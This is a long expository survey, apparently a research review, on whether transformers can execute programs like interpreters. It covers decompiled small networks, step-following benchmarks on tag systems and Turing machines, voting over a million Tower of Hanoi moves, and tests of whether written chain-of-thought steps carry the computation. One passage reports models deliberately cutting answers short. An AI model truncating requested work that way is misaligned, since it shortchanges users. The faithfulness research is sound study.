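| Text so far | Shares of start marker, a and b | Depth | Allowed next |
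|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | a, end |
| a a b | 1/4, 2/4, 1/4 | 1 | a, b |
| a a a a | 1/5, 4/5, 0 | 4 | b |
| a a b b | 1/5, 2/5, 2/5 | 0 | a, end |

So the network counts brackets. It needs no stack, because with one kind of bracket only the depth matters. The second line of the program is still a learned function, and the researchers worked out what it does by examining sample inputs.

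These results support the RASP conjecture, which predicts that transformers work on inputs longer than those in training when the task has a short program. The failures are harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues suggest that networks that fail on longer inputs have no short program to find, but there were only six such networks, and the method can miss a program that exists. It failed on the network for brackets of depth three because it couldn't replace layer normalization, even though that network worked on longer inputs. The method also applies only to small networks with an older kind of position encoding. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model would reduce to a simple program, though they think it might contain short programs for particular tasks.

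### Checking the explanation

A program that agrees with a network on 90 percent of inputs may be wrong about the rare cases, which are often where a general procedure and a narrow one differ. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, looked for such cases in transformers whose restricted design lets software extract their computation as Python code. One extracted program labels each number in a list with how often it occurs. It scored 100 percent on a sample of test lists, but on a list of seven 4s it answered 6 instead of 7.

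The code showed that the program counted the seven 4s correctly, but 7 wasn't among its possible answers because no training example had required it. Another network of the same design failed on 42 of the 335,922 possible lists, or about one in 8,000, so a random test could easily miss the problem. After the researchers added training examples with larger counts, five newly trained networks got every list right. Checking every list amounts to a proof, but it is possible only because the lists have at most seven items and six different values.

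Accuracy also depends on whether one scores individual outputs or complete answers. On a task that requires ranking numbers by frequency, the best of the original programs got 83 percent of the individual outputs right but only 16 percent of the complete answers. For addition, the figures were 75 and 3 percent. Even readable code didn't always explain such failures well. In one ranking example, the program counted the 4s correctly, but the last step weighted that count in a way that led to the wrong answer. Lee and colleagues could explain individual mistakes but couldn't state the full ranking algorithm.

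Methods for finding states have a different weakness, because they can find states that training didn't create. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, tested one on data with a known answer. A process with four hidden states produced sequences of six visible symbols, and small transformers learned to predict them. The method sorted the transformers' internal vectors into four groups, treated each group as a state and estimated how often one followed another. In the table, lower numbers mean a closer match to the true process:

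| How clearly symbols reveal the state | Trained network | Untrained network | Shuffled states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Moderately | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Barely | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

When the symbols revealed the state clearly, the method worked almost as well on a network with random weights, because the input already contained the pattern and the random network passed it along. Only the moderate case showed a clear benefit from training. Comparing the results only with shuffled states would have made the easy case look like evidence that the network had learned the pattern.

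Swapping internal vectors between runs, known as patching, was more informative. A vector from a different state changed the output more than one from the same state, but this difference shrank from 0.227 in the clear case to 0.072 and then 0.002. The objection applies less to the automaton Zhang and colleagues found than to a result based only on grouping vectors, because they used patching and linked the neurons to the states the network wrote.

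### Circuits in large language models

Large language models are much harder to decompile, and most circuits researchers have found in them each do one narrow job. Copying circuits are the best established. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that induction heads, which do this kind of copying, recur in models of different kinds and sizes.

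Researchers have also found circuits for binding, or keeping track of which value belongs to which name. Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt, whose work Wu and colleagues cite, found that language models mark an entity and its attribute with matching vectors. After reading "Ann has the pen and Bob has the key", a model could use these vectors to connect Ann with the pen. An interpreter would need something similar to look up variables.

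Arithmetic is more disputed. In 2024 Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues argued that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a sparse set of neurons that each respond to a simple pattern. To add 23 and 45, one neuron might respond to results between 60 and 80 and another to results that end in 8. Neither computes the sum, but with enough such neurons, 68 gets the highest score. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports that in three Llama models, these neurons respond to largely the same patterns whether a problem appears in symbols, words or code, though agreement was lower for division. A model can therefore use the same mechanism for several formats even if that mechanism isn't a general algorithm.

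*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) presents evidence of more structure, with separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds. Intervening on one group changes mainly its own digit. This resembles the method taught in school, except that the school method also passes carries from right to left. According to *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025), language models predict a carry using only the next digit position. In 147 + 255, the first digit of the answer depends on whether the tens produce a carry. By themselves they don't, because 4 + 5 = 9. But the units add up to 12, which raises the tens to 10 and the hundreds from 3 to 4. A model that uses only the tens to predict the carry may therefore start the answer with 3.

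These findings are compatible, since each digit's group of neurons could itself consist of heuristics. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) also points out that heuristics and exact computation can coexist in one model, as they did in Wu and colleagues' network. A model that uses heuristics to add single digits within one pass could still follow a general procedure for long addition across many passes, and get the right answer, if it writes down every carry.

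Most of the evidence on code execution is behavioural. *CWM* (2025) describes a language model that can predict the values of a Python program's variables line by line. On a benchmark that asks for the output of short functions, it was right about 88 percent of the time when it wrote a full execution trace and 94 percent when it reasoned in ordinary language. These scores don't show which components update the variables. *Thinking Machines* (2025) argues that language models don't simulate execution internally at all, but reconstruct a program's state from patterns in familiar code, and so fail when code departs from those patterns. An interpreter that works only on some inputs could produce the same failures, so behaviour alone can't show which explanation is right.

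### Has anyone found an interpreter?

No published work appears to have located an interpreter inside a trained transformer. Researchers have found counters, copiers, lookup circuits and finite-state automata, and most of these follow a rule stored in the weights. *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver* (2024) describes a network that reads a logical formula from its input and then tries out the possible values of the formula's variables, always using the same procedure.

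Two small networks come closer to an interpreter because they get more of their instructions from the input. Wu and colleagues' network follows whatever chain of assignments the program contains, but it can't loop, branch or change a variable. *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization* (2025) traces how another network infers from examples which colour each symbol stands for and then applies a function to the symbols in a query. Altering the circuit changed the network's answers in predictable ways. An interpreter would have to combine such lookups with a way to choose the next instruction and update its memory.

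The best places to look are transformers trained to run programs given as input. Xu and colleagues tested their MicroPy network on programs and examined its mistakes, but they report no analysis of its circuits. Papailiopoulos likewise reports only behavioural tests of the SUBLEQ network. Nobody has shown how either network runs the programs it is given.

The SUBLEQ network would be a good candidate for patching, since it has only six layers and its code and weights are public. Researchers could look for components like those in its hand-built counterpart, which fetch an instruction, fetch two numbers, subtract them and choose the next instruction. If they found the internal value that specifies where to store the result, replacing it with another address should make the same result appear in a different cell. If the same components did this for all 32 cells and for any program, that would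 be strong evidence of an interpreter. If each cell had its own components, the network would look more like a large collection of special cases.

*Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) is a possible exception. It proves that two learned controllers are exact universal interpreters. For every correctly encoded Turing machine and every nonempty binary input, they match a reference interpreter at each step, even if the run never ends. But these controllers were extracted after training, and they work by moving through numbered states and operating heads on a grid. The proof shows that learning can produce an exact interpreter, but it doesn't show that a transformer's weights contain one.

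## How long language models can run a machine without error

One way to test whether a large language model behaves like an interpreter is to give it the rules of a random machine and count the steps it writes out correctly before its first mistake. This test doesn't require locating an interpreter inside the model, which nobody has done.

### Tag systems

Tag systems suit this kind of test because they are even simpler than Turing machines. A tag system has a string of symbols and one rule for each symbol. At each step it reads the first symbol, adds the symbols that its rule specifies to the end of the string, and deletes the first m symbols. It halts when fewer than m symbols are left. This example, with m = 2, comes from Wu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Reasoning of Large Language Models*:

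```
rules     A → EDABC   B → D   C → EEEDD   D → BC   E → D

start     B A E E C
step 1    E E C D          read B, add D, delete B A
step 2    C D D            read E, add D, delete E E
step 3    D E E E D D      read C, add EEEDD, delete C D
 ...
step 17   B C
step 18   D                fewer than two symbols, so halt
```

Tag systems with m = 2 are enough to simulate any Turing machine. They read only every other symbol, so if a model accidentally drops one, it will later read the symbols it should have skipped.

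The benchmark that Wu and his co-authors built, TMBench, has 100 random tag systems with five symbols and m = 2. A model has to write out up to 30 steps of each (11 of the systems halt sooner). One metric is the share of strings that are correct at a given step, and a second averages this over all the steps, with or without extra weight on the later ones. The strictest is the pass rate, the percentage of systems that a model runs to the end without a mistake. Here are some of the pass rates, next to the same models' scores on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high school students:

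| Model | TMBench pass rate (%) | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94 | 92.0 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 86 | 83.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82 | 52.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69 | 61.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45 | 79.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 26 | 48.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 22 | 85.7 |
| o3-mini | 7 | 87.3 |

Wu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.882 between the pass rate and a model's average score on AIME and two other tests of mathematics and science. But they calculated it from 12 of their 35 models, leaving out DeepSeek-V3, o3-mini and every Qwen3 model. Across all 35, the correlation is about 0.5. Some reasoning models may have low pass rates because each answer is limited to 16,384 tokens, which a model can use up by thinking before it writes the first string. Either way, the benchmark is weak evidence that running a machine and solving mathematics problems depend on the same ability.

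In another test, Gemini 2.5 Pro ran ten systems for as long as it could, up to 1,000 steps. The earliest failure came at step 16 and the latest at step 683. The team concludes that a model that generates text one token at a time must eventually fail. That can't be the whole explanation, because the small MicroPy network also generates one token at a time and made no errors in 224,708 steps.

### Random Turing machines

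In November 2026, Lima and colleagues published a similar test with actual Turing machines. They generated 116 random machines with two to eight states, starting tapes of 8 to 64 symbols, and runs of 8 to 128 steps. Their prompt breaks each step of the machine into seven small operations:

1. Find the state in the text of the tape.
2. Copy the symbol to its right, which is the one under the head.
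3. Copy the symbol to its left.
4. Look up the matching rule.
5. Write down the piece of text that has to change.
6. Write down its replacement.
7. Make the substitution.

Each request to the model was for one step of the machine. Software checked each answer and ended the run at the first error. In the first step of INVERT, for example, the model replaces `Q0S1` with `S0Q0`, which changes the 1 to a 0 and moves the head to the right.

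The number of error-free runs fell sharply after about 20 steps for all four models. When the models received the whole conversation so far, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best by a wide margin and GPT-5.2 was second on long runs. Both completed some runs of 128 steps. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 never completed a run of that length, and no model did when it received only the latest tape.

From step 60 onward, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was below 25 percent. Lima and his co-authors explain this as the chance that the model gets a step right, but their formula measures something else:

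$$A(i)=\frac{\text{runs with at least } i \text{ correct steps}}{\text{runs on machines that need at least } i \text{ steps}}$$

Since every run ends at its first error, this is the share of runs that are free of errors at step i. If the model got only 25 percent of steps right, its chance of reaching step 60 without an error would be less than one in 10³⁶. The figure also comes from a small sample. Only 44 of the machines need 60 steps or more, so at most 10 runs had reached that point without an error.

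### How errors add up

The simplest model of these runs assumes that every step fails independently with the same probability ε, and that a single error ruins the run. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives the chance of completing N steps under these assumptions:

$$(1-\varepsilon)^N\le e^{-\varepsilon N}$$

If 25 percent of runs survive 60 steps, the accuracy per step is the sixtieth root of 0.25, or about 97.7 percent. That is one error in 44 steps. The same formula shows how reliable a model has to be for longer runs:

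| Errors per step | Steps with a 50 percent chance of no error | Steps with a 99 percent chance of no error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 44 | 30 | less than 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 10 |
| 1 in 1 million | 693,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 69 million | 1 million |

Raising a model's single-step accuracy by just 0.9 percentage points, from 99 to 99.9 percent, lets it run about ten times as long before making an error. For this reason, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that short tests can hide how much models are improving.

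A model's error rate depends on the machine. Gemini 2.5 Pro's pass rate on TMBench corresponds to roughly one error in 485 steps, an error rate about 11 times lower than on the Turing machines. Models do better still on ordinary code. In *L0-Reasoning Bench* (Sun, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025), they trace simple Python programs line by line after seeing four traces of the same program on other inputs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 95.1 percent of its traces entirely right. The traces average 126 steps, so this is about one error in 2,500 steps.

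The format may explain much of this gap. Lima and his co-authors gave no worked examples and wrote the tape without spaces, as in `_S0Q0S1S0S0S1S1S0S0_`. The model had to copy out the whole tape at every step. The machines that run for 60 steps or more start with an average of 32 symbols, so if copying caused all of Gemini's errors, Gemini miscopied only about one symbol in 1,400. Runs got worse as tapes got longer, but the number of steps mattered more, so copying probably explains only some of the errors.

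### Where independence fails

Some machines may be much harder for a model than others. Suppose the model never makes an error on a quarter of them and always makes one early on the rest. Then 25 percent of runs survive 60 steps, as before, but 25 percent also survive 600. With independent errors, only about one run in a million would get that far. We therefore can't predict survival over much longer runs from the survival rate at one run length.

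The error rate can also rise during a run. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first total right. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by the fifteenth word.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors these answers contained, the more often a model got the hundredth total wrong. Larger models were just as susceptible. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer weren't affected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

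This is compatible with Lima and his co-authors' finding that models did better with the whole conversation than with only the latest tape. Their software ended each run at the first error, so the conversation contained only correct steps, which could serve as worked examples.

*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) also found that models did worse on longer procedures than a constant error rate per step would predict. On 5-step procedures, models completed an average of 94.7 percent of the steps before their first error. At a constant error rate, that average would fall to about 47 percent on 95-step procedures, but it fell to 36.1 percent.

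### Newer models

Sinha and his co-authors also measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in a single reply with at least 80 percent accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without writing any reasoning, very large models managed at most six. Addition is easier than running a machine, because a model can add the numbers in any order, whereas each step of a machine depends on the one before. Still, GPT-5 handled 18 times as many numbers as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did best in the Turing machine study.

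That study also left most settings at their defaults. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 wrote about 6,000 tokens per run in the full-conversation mode, compared with 37,000 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their runs were shorter, but they may also have reasoned little before answering. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the strongest public models of late 2026. The fall below 25 percent at step 60 was measured on a 2025 model with one prompt, and current models may last far longer.

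### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) began a public argument about what such failures mean. It tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size. In the best known, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed. Only one disk can move at a time, and a larger disk can never go on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

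Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but almost always failed with eight, which takes 255. Near that point, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt made no real difference. Researchers at Apple, who ran the tests, concluded that reasoning models don't develop general problem-solving abilities.

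Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiment in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by Claude Opus. Some models had deliberately cut their answers short, with remarks such as "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Another puzzle, in which pairs of people cross a river, has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, yet the researchers had counted these cases as failures. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes the same criticism. Lawsen also asked several models for a program to solve the 15-disk puzzle rather than a list of moves. They nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials.

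Shojaee and colleagues then dropped the unsolvable cases and all tests with more than 12 disks, but kept their conclusion. They pointed out that with eight disks, the first wrong move comes at around move 40 of 255. By Lawsen's corrected estimate, the models had room to write out the solution for 12 disks, so length limits can't explain wrong moves with eight. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3.1 failed at about the same size when they had to write the whole solution at once.

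Lawsen's test with programs shows that the models know the algorithm, but an ordinary computer would have to execute it. The models' failure when given the algorithm is more relevant to whether a model can act as a computer, and it suggests a problem with execution.

Claude's error rate must rise with the number of disks, because at a constant rate of one error in 40 moves it would have failed more than half of the five-disk puzzles, which it almost always solved. This may be because the required answer is a list of moves that doesn't show where the disks are. The model has to use earlier moves to work out which disk is on top of a peg, much as the hand-built transformers search a log for the latest write to a cell. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* offers some support for this. Using the wrong earlier value accounted for 14.8 percent of first errors when a step needed only the previous result,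 and for 22 to 26 percent when it needed older ones.

Part of the original finding no longer holds for later models. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 Pro solved block-stacking puzzles, another of the four types, at sizes where standard planning programs failed.

### A million steps by voting

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without reasoning training, solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. In each request, the model received the strategy, the current positions of the disks and the previous move, and it returned one move and the resulting positions, so it never had to reconstruct the positions from a list of moves. The error rate was about one in 1,000 and stayed roughly the same as the number of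 disks grew.

At that rate, the model would have a 50 percent chance of an error by about move 700. The researchers therefore repeated each request until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If p is the probability of a correct answer and there is only one competing wrong answer, the correct one wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}}$$

With p = 0.999, a lead of two votes reduces the error rate to one in a million, which gives the whole run a 35 percent chance of success. A lead of three reduces it to one in a billion and raises the chance to 99.9 percent. The actual run used a lead of three and finished without an error.

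Voting helps only if the model makes different mistakes when it repeats a step. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10 percent of the time, often because the model was stuck in a confused line of reasoning. The researchers threw out answers of more than 750 tokens and any in the wrong format. This reduced the number of steps where the first two votes were both wrong, though one step still needed 18 rounds of voting.

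Voting on whole runs reduces errors much less than voting on single steps, because two long runs agree only if they agree at every step. In *L0-Reasoning Bench*, a vote among 31 complete traces raised the accuracy of the model QwQ-32B from 86.6 to 96.1 percent. This cut errors by a factor of about 3.4, whereas requiring a lead of three votes on single steps cuts them by a factor of a million.

In the million-step run, software stored the positions and counted votes, but the language model did the computing by applying the puzzle's rules. However, the model executed only one short, well-known strategy, so the run isn't evidence that it could execute arbitrary programs for a million steps.

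### A missing procedure or an unreliable one

A model that fails at step 60 may have no general procedure for following rules, only methods that work on familiar cases, or it may have a general procedure that it executes unreliably. Researchers can tell which from the pattern of errors, but not from the number of errors alone.

A general procedure should work equally well whatever the symbols are called. When Wu and colleagues replaced the letters in their tag systems with digits, Greek letters or special characters, most models' scores changed, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed high. Its stable score suggests a general procedure, because a method tied to particular symbols should fail when the symbols change. The other models' changed scores are weaker evidence against one, because a model may split unusual symbols into tokens that are harder to copy.

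Repeating the same steps also helps distinguish random slips, which should occur at different steps each time, from a gap in the procedure, which should keep producing errors at the same steps. Meyerson and colleagues ran GPT-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps, and no step went wrong in both runs. At an error rate of one in 1,000, each run would have had about ten errors, so a fixed gap should have produced some overlap.

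It also helps to know which part of a step went wrong. *LEAD* (2026) uses a format for the Tower of Hanoi and a checkers puzzle that separates mistakes in choosing a move from mistakes in updating the position. A model that always chooses the wrong move in one kind of situation is missing part of the procedure, while one that chooses correctly but loses a disk when copying the position has the procedure and made a slip in carrying it out.

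On TMBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro did equally well when a tag system deleted anywhere from two to nine symbols per step, but it got steadily worse from ten onward and failed almost completely above 15. The same procedure works for every number, which suggests a gap in what the model learned. But the model could also be miscounting, since it has more chances to slip when counting off 12 symbols than two. If it should delete 12 but sometimes deletes 11 and sometimes 13, it is miscounting, whereas if it always deletes nine, it probably never learned to go further.

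The evidence suggests that Gemini 2.5 Pro has a general but unreliable procedure, since it ran 94 of 100 random systems correctly and didn't depend on familiar symbols. The smallest models on TMBench, with fewer than four billion parameters, had trouble with even the first step, so they may have no such procedure. For models in between, a low score may reflect the format more than the model. Llama 4 Maverick passed only 19 percent of TMBench, yet it correctly applied all 1,857 rules of a universal machine when Lewandowski and colleagues gave it a carefully tuned prompt and two symbols at a time.

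## Whether the written steps of reasoning carry the computation

When Lima and colleagues gave a model only the latest tape at each step, the text had to serve as its memory. A model working on an algebra problem can also reread the question and use its internal vectors from earlier tokens, so it might reach the answer without relying on the steps it has written. Researchers test whether it relies on those steps by changing them. If the text is the memory of a calculation, changing a value should change the answer in a way researchers can predict.

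### Changing one value

Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, trained the small language model Qwen-2.5-1.5B to multiply by the method taught in school, writing down every digit and carry. They then changed single numbers in its working. In 8493 × 7, the first product is 3 × 7 = 21, so the carry is 2. They changed it to 4:

```
original    9 × 7 + 2 = 65    write 5, carry 6    product 59451
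changed     9 × 7 + 4 = 67    write 7, carry 6    product 59471
```

The model answered 59471, the result that follows from the false carry. It used the carry written in the text instead of recomputing it from the question.

Edits most often failed because the model took a shortcut. When it multiplied 7967 by the digit 1, a false carry changed the next digit in the working but not the product, because the model had simply copied 7967. A chain of thought can therefore contain a value that the model writes down correctly but never uses.

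In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) tested two general models without further training. Each prompt lists facts of the form "The r of X is Y" about invented names and asks a question that takes two to six successive lookups. The model writes down the name it finds at each step. The researchers replaced one of these names with another from the prompt, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. Qwen3-4B gave the answer that the new name implies in 88.2 percent of 873 edits.

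They also used activation patching, which leaves the text unchanged. At the tokens where the model names the result of a step, they replaced the layer 8 vectors with those from a run that had a different name there. This produced the predicted answer in 76.9 percent of cases, compared with 11.3 percent when they patched random positions. They conclude that text edits overstate how much a model relies on its steps. But a patch in layer 8 leaves the original name in the layers below, where later tokens can still attend to it, so incomplete patching may account for some of the difference between the two methods. Editing the text also tests more directly whether the text serves as memory.

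The smaller Qwen3-1.7B used its steps less reliably. Patching produced the predicted answer in 68 percent of cases with two lookups and 30 percent with six. Editing the text produced the predicted answer 9 to 19 percentage points more often than patching, but the rate still fell with more lookups.

Both figures come only from runs in which the model originally gave the right answer in the required format (224 of 250 for the larger model and 120 of 250 for the smaller one). A model may rely on its steps differently when it is going to get the answer wrong. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) describes a design that avoids this selection by scoring every run. The design also includes edits that change the wording but not the meaning, which should leave the answer unchanged.

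### Which sentences change the answer

Another test is to cut the chain of thought short and make the model answer immediately. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this with a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. They used 20 solutions, averaging 144 sentences, to 10 difficult mathematics problems, and made the model answer 100 times after each sentence. Sentences that carry out a calculation shifted these answers the most.

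This test can miss a sentence whose effect comes later. A decision to try another method changes nothing if the model has to answer before trying it. Bogdan and colleagues therefore also let the model finish its reasoning, 100 times with a given sentence S in place and 100 times with a new sentence T that the model wrote instead. They kept the cases where T differed in meaning from S and defined the importance of S as

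$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'\mid T\not\approx S)\;\big\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

Here A is the final answer with S, A′ is the final answer with T, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much their distributions differ. By this measure, sentences that state a plan or express doubt affected the final answer more than calculations did.

One of the problems asks how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model first reasons that five digits at four bits each make 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary, which takes only three digits. In the thirteenth sentence the model starts to convert the number to decimal, and from there it reaches 19 far more often. Forcing an answer at that sentence doesn't show this effect, because the model hasn't done the conversion yet.

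Calculations can score low even if later steps use their results, because once the model has decided to convert the number, nearly every continuation will arrive at 419,430, whatever the next sentence is. Resampling therefore finds the points where the reasoning could have gone another way, whereas editing a value shows whether later steps use it. Bogdan and colleagues came closer to testing whether later steps use a result by blocking all attention to one sentence at a time. Blocking the sentence that states 419,430 markedly affected two later sentences that check the figure. Across the 20 solutions, though, the effects of blocking and resampling were only weakly correlated, at 0.20 on average.

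### What filler tokens add

If a model needs only extra room to compute, meaningless tokens should help as much as written steps. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues found that replacing a model's reasoning with dots brought no benefit. Newer models do benefit. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, gave two large open models questions such as this one, shortened here:

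```
ab = 51;  da = 2ab − 21;  what is 3da − 79?

51  →  102  →  81  →  243  →  164
```

When required to answer immediately, DeepSeek V3 had an accuracy of 31 percent and Kimi K2 had 18 percent. Adding filler between the question and the answer raised these to 61 and 36 percent. On a simpler task, dots, numbers in order and letters in order worked about equally well as filler, while scrambled sequences helped less.

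Brauer and colleagues could read many of the intermediate values from the network's vectors at the filler positions. They also moved the stored vectors for 100 filler dots from one question to another with the same arithmetic but a different intermediate value. This changed the answer in 35 percent of 409 pairs, but the model gave the exact answer to the question the vectors came from in only 6 percent. The vectors at the dots held information that the model used, but the model also used information from elsewhere.

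Each filler token gives the network another column of vectors to work with, but no more layers. A dot is the same dot whatever the network has computed, so it can't carry a result from the last layer back to the first. London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, proved what this allows. With a fixed number of layers, vectors whose length grows with log n, and a number of pause tokens polynomial in the input length, transformers solve exactly these classes of problem:

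| Precision | Class | Gates in the circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | AC0 | AND, OR and NOT |
| Logarithmic | TC0 | The same, plus threshold gates |

One construction assigns a pause token to every gate and every wire of a circuit. One transformer layer copies values onto the wires, and the next combines them at the gates. More pause tokens allow more gates to run in parallel, but a deeper circuit needs a deeper transformer. If TC0 is smaller than P, no number of pause tokens can replace a long chain of thought.

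A transformer with room for extra computation doesn't necessarily learn to use it. London and Kanade trained two-layer networks on parity. Without pause tokens, the networks did no better than guessing on 100-bit strings. Pause tokens helped considerably, but only when training also supplied the correct output of one threshold gate at each pause token. When training scored only the final answer, no version learned the task.

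The results for the large models are consistent with this. In DeepSeek V3, the values 51, 102, 81, 243 and 164 in a problem like the one above appear in the same order in successively deeper layers, with or without dots. The dots spread this single pass through the layers over more positions. When the model writes its reasoning, each value instead appears just before the model writes it.

### How much fits into one pass

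Ryan Greenblatt measured how many dependent lookups a model can do without writing anything. One question in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* asks for the flower of the US state whose number in order of joining the union is the age at which Pushkin died. The steps are 37, Nebraska and goldenrod. These are some of the results, with filler for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro:

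| Model | Two lookups (%) | Three lookups (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 34 |

With four lookups, every model was at or near chance. Filler raised Gemini's scores, which were 46 and 18 percent without it. Greenblatt couldn't switch off Gemini's reasoning and instead counted any answer with visible reasoning as wrong, so there is a small chance that some hidden reasoning went undetected.

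Recalling the facts is part of the difficulty. When Greenblatt put tables of the facts in the prompt and repeated the problem, Claude Opus 4.5 solved all the problems that needed two or three lookups and more than 75 percent of those that needed four. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

A model's ability to combine facts also depends on how it learned them, which would be strange if the ability came from a general lookup procedure. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models could combine an invented fact from fine-tuning with a natural one, but couldn't combine two invented facts. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), most models trained from scratch couldn't answer two-step questions about birth years. Only those with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training reached about 50 percent accuracy, and they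 lost most of their advantage over guessing when 500 tokens of other text preceded the question.

A single forward pass can solve some problems that people would work out on paper. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt tested Opus 4.5 on 907 mostly easy competition problems. It solved 45 percent without written reasoning, 51 percent with filler tokens and 91 percent when it could reason in text. With each problem repeated five times, it solved about half of those estimated to take a strong high school student three to four minutes.

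### Training on traces from the wrong maze

A network could also learn to write steps that have nothing to do with its answer. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues trained networks of about 380 million parameters to find a route through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. One network learned from routes alone. A second also learned to write out the trace of A*, a standard search algorithm, before giving the route. The trace lists each cell when the algorithm finds it and again when the algorithm finishes with it, along with the cell's distance from the start and estimated distance to the goal. A third network trained on the same mazes and routes, but the researchers shuffled the traces so that each maze was paired with a trace from a different one.

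Each network trained on 500,000 mazes made by one method, Wilson's algorithm. The table gives the percentage of correct routes on 1,000 new mazes of each kind:

| Test mazes | Routes only | Correct traces | Shuffled traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| Kruskal | 6.9 | 83.2 | 85.0 |
| Depth-first | 0.0 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Caves with loops | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 |

The network trained on shuffled traces never wrote a valid trace before a correct route, yet it did about as well as the network trained on correct traces, or better. Its lead on Wilson mazes grew after reinforcement learning, when it scored 99.5 percent and the other network scored 89.6 percent.

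The network trained on correct traces learned to write valid ones for Wilson mazes, where 97.7 percent of its correct routes followed a fully valid trace. In a separate test on mazes that needed longer searches than any in training, only 52 percent of its correct routes did. The lengths of its traces tracked the true length of the search on Wilson mazes, with a rank correlation of 0.98, but not on mazes of an unfamiliar kind, where the correlation was 0.02. An interpreter for A* would follow the algorithm on both kinds of maze.

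Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that any help from traces doesn't come from what they mean to a reader. The shuffled traces are strong evidence of that for these mazes, but mazes may not need serial memory. Finding a route is closely related to deciding whether two points in a network are connected, which a transformer can do by repeatedly doubling the distance it has covered. Wilson's method places 225 junctions on the grid, so eight doublings are enough. The transformer also writes the route itself one move at a time.

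An irrelevant trace could therefore work like filler, giving the network room for a parallel search. It could also help during training by teaching the network how cells and distances relate. The accuracy figures fit both explanations. Training on the same mazes with dots in place of the traces would help distinguish them.

Another experiment suggests that networks may learn either to use the trace's content or to ignore it. With 50,000 training mazes, shuffling a small share of the traces lowered accuracy, but shuffling more of them eventually brought it back to the original level or above. Wrong traces would lower accuracy only in a network that relies on their content.

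### When a model has to write

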